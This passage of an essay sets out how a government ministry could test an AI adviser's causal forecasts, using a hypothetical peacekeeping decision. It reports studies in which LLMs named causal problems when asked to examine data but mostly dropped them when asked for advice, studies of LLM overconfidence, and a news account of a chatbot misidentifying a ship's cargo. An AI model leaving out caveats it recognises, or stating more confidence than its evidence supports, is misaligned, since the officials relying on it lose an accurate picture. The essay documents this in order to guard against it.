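Researchers can check whether predicted effects are well calibrated if they can assign the intervention at random. They would take all the districts where the adviser predicts, say, a 20-point fall in the risk of violence, give the programme to a random half, and compare the two halves. For the same precision, this needs about four times as many cases as a check on ordinary forecasts. With 200 districts, the margin of error would be about 7 points on a single rate but about 13 on the difference between the halves. A prediction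 of 20 points would therefore look accurate even if the true effect was 10.

Vivalt could check the models' ranges for treatment effects because nearly all the studies had randomised comparison groups. No such collection of trials exists for peacekeeping missions, so a ministry cannot directly check whether an adviser is overconfident about them.

### Caveats that disappear when the user wants advice

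A ministry might at least expect a capable AI system to warn it when the evidence can't support a causal claim. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) tested whether four LLMs do this, using six scenarios about companies that had adopted AI. Each scenario included a correlation that didn't establish a cause. In one, firms that used AI agents held fewer meetings, but they might have adopted the agents because they already wanted fewer meetings.

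Okumura gave each LLM every scenario with two kinds of request, one for an academic examination of the data from the perspective of causal relationships, and one for advice on what management should do, in a form suitable for a meeting. Each combination was run ten times, for a total of 480 answers. An answer counted as cautious only if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or reverse causation, and not if it just gave a vague warning like "please consider carefully".

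He then repeated the advice requests and followed each answer with one sentence asking the LLM to reconsider its judgment from the perspective of causal relationships.

| Model | Cautious when examining the data | Cautious when giving advice | Cautious after the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
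| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

The LLMs could evidently recognise the problems but usually left them out of their advice. The wording of the request mattered a great deal. Of the 35 cautious answers to requests for advice, 34 came from one scenario, in which the user asked how the company should judge whether to adopt AI. In the other five scenarios, the user asked for a plan or a way to present one, and only 1 of 200 answers was cautious.

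Okumura proposes that training LLMs to be helpful suppresses their caution when a user wants something practical. That may be right, but the experiment can't establish it. The academic request explicitly asked for causal scrutiny and the practical one didn't, so the LLMs may simply have answered what they were asked. Okumura also limited most answers to about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), which may have left little room for caveats after a full management plan. Asking for both advice and causal scrutiny in one message would help to separate these explanations.

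None of the test's six scenarios contained good causal evidence, so an LLM that always objected would have scored 100%. The reminder might make LLMs doubt a sound randomised trial as readily as they doubt weak evidence. The score also measures only whether an answer names a problem, so an LLM could score well without changing its recommendation.

The scenarios were all about business, the prompts were in Japanese, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the answers, including its own. Okumura graded 50 of the answers without seeing Claude's grades and agreed with 90% of them, but all 50 answers came from one model. These limits matter, but a few grading errors could not explain a drop from nearly 100% to under 20%.

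A ministry can easily apply this lesson. It should ask "how should we judge whether peacekeepers would help?" before it asks for a plan, and ask it again once it has the plan. Okumura suggests giving the second check to a separate AI agent that didn't write the plan. He didn't test this, but it would be easy to try.

### Stated confidence and the people who rely on it

The evidence is mixed on how well LLMs' confidence matches their accuracy. Okumura cites work from 2022 in which an LLM's confidence tracked its accuracy to some extent but was too high on hard tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions released in January 2025, the leading models of the time answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly, and their stated confidence was typically off by more than 70 percentage points. These figures exaggerate the problem, because the organisers had kept only questions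 that leading models got wrong. Newer models did far better on Vivalt's questions, where their 80% ranges contained the result about 80% of the time.

A 2025 paper by Adam Kalai and three colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech offers one explanation for overconfidence. Most tests give an LLM a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers its score. Kalai and his colleagues propose deducting points for errors. If a wrong answer loses nine points, an LLM gains on average only by answering when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

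LLMs may also be poor at identifying why they are uncertain. Nemkova and Indukuri's best method gave Llama an instruction matched to the kind of uncertainty it identified. When the researchers picked the kind at random instead, F1 fell from 0.379 to 0.338, which was not statistically significant. The test had too few escalations to rule out a benefit from Llama identifying the kind of uncertainty, but much of the improvement may have come from varying the instructions, whether or not they matched the problem.

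Even a well-calibrated LLM can mislead people if its wording doesn't show how uncertain it is. In experiments published in 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people an LLM's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the LLM's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers changed the wording to match the LLM's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate. A ministry could therefore ask for a probability and a short reason instead of a long, persuasive memo.

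People also misjudge how well they have done with an LLM's help. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law-school entrance test and let them use ChatGPT. They scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

Experience with AI may not solve this. In that study, people who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. But when Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) had 9,000 people in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human, over-reliance was a problem mainly for those who knew a little about AI, and it levelled off among those who knew the most. Okumura also cites older research on automation in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people skip independent checks more often when they are overloaded, as most officials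 are in a crisis.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began to plan a response, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". American forces prepared to intercept the ship, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which summarises CNN's story. Officials called off the operation after finding that an AI chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo.

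The account relies on four anonymous sources, and US Central Command had not commented when the story came out. It is also not publicly known whether the chatbot gave a caveat that the analyst left out, or gave none.

The report was wrong about the ship's cargo, which is an error of fact rather than of causal modelling. Comparing causal graphs or using a reliability table wouldn't have caught it, because both methods rely on the facts as reported. The remedy is for a person to trace each decisive fact to its source before anyone acts on it. Factual errors are at least easier to catch than causal ones, because someone can check the cargo without estimating what would happen if the navy boarded the ship.

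### The checks applied to peacekeepers

Suppose the AI adviser tells the foreign ministry, with 90% confidence, that peacekeepers would cut a country's risk of renewed war from 60% to 20%. The war ended in a stalemate, so this is a hard case. Once officials have confirmed the basic facts, such as whether both armies are still intact, they can compare the prediction with a baseline. In the invented table of 200 countries, war returned in 60% of hard cases without peacekeepers and 40% with them, so the adviser is predicting twice the usual effect. The table doesn't rule this out, because only 20 hard cases went without a mission, and the 95% range for the effect runs from a 44-point fall in the risk to a 4-point rise. But the adviser should be able to name something about this country that would make a mission unusually effective. If it can't, the ministry should assume a 20-point fall.

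Officials should next look for rival causal graphs by opening a new session, leaving out the original advice, and asking for the most plausible graph in which a mission does no good. In one candidate, missions encourage small armed factions to hold out for a seat at the talks, which raises the risk of war by 6 points. Records of earlier missions may help officials choose between the graphs. If most factions had formed before the troops arrived, the missions can't have created them.

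The ministry can then work out how sure it must be of the adviser's graph for the recommendation to stand. Suppose a mission costs €500 million and the ministry values preventing a war at €5 billion. A mission is worth sending if it lowers the risk by more than 10 points. If q is the probability that the adviser's graph is right and the rival is the only alternative, the expected fall in risk, in points, is

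20q − 6(1 − q) = 26q − 6

This exceeds 10 when q is above about 62%. With the adviser's own figure of 40 points instead of 20, q would only have to exceed 35%. If officials think the adviser's graph is 80% likely to be right, they should send the mission on either figure, and they needn't spend months arguing about the size of the effect. If they think it is 50% likely, the decision depends on the size of the effect, so they should look for more evidence about that.

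Next, the ministry should check the adviser's past scores on similar cases. A Brier score for forecasts of elections and share prices is of little use here. The ministry needs the adviser's saved forecasts for countries just out of a civil war, with a note of which ones governments acted on, since action changes the outcome. There may be only a dozen. If the adviser's 90% forecasts come true 70% of the time, it will still get at least 10 out of 12 right about a quarter of the time. A good score on so few cases shouldn't persuade the ministry to accept the adviser's "90% confident" as accurate, but a bad score is a good reason to go back to the baseline.

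If the advice has passed the earlier checks, the ministry can try a small part of the plan that it can undo. A full mission is hard to reverse, because armed groups may rush into areas the troops leave. Unarmed monitors on a three-month contract are easier to withdraw. The ministry could send them to 20 of 40 similar districts, chosen at random, and count the districts in each group where someone breaks the ceasefire. This would test one arrow in the causal graph, from outside observers to fewer violations, but not whether a mission prevents a war. Even if monitors reduced the share of districts with a violation from 50% to 20%, a very large effect, a trial of this size would detect it only about half the time at best. A disappointing result should therefore lower the ministry's confidence in the advice but not settle the question.

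Before sending the monitors, the ministry should use the rival graph to write down what would make it withdraw them. If that graph is right, new armed factions should appear where the monitors are and not elsewhere, so the ministry could agree to withdraw them if factions form in at least five more monitored districts than unmonitored ones. A rule based only on the monitored districts would be a mistake, because violence may rise across the whole country even while the monitors keep it lower than it would have been. Frequent checks also raise the risk of a false alarm. If each monthly review has an independent 5% chance of one, a programme extended to a year has a 46% chance of at least one. The ministry should either set a single date for the decision or require stronger evidence at each review.
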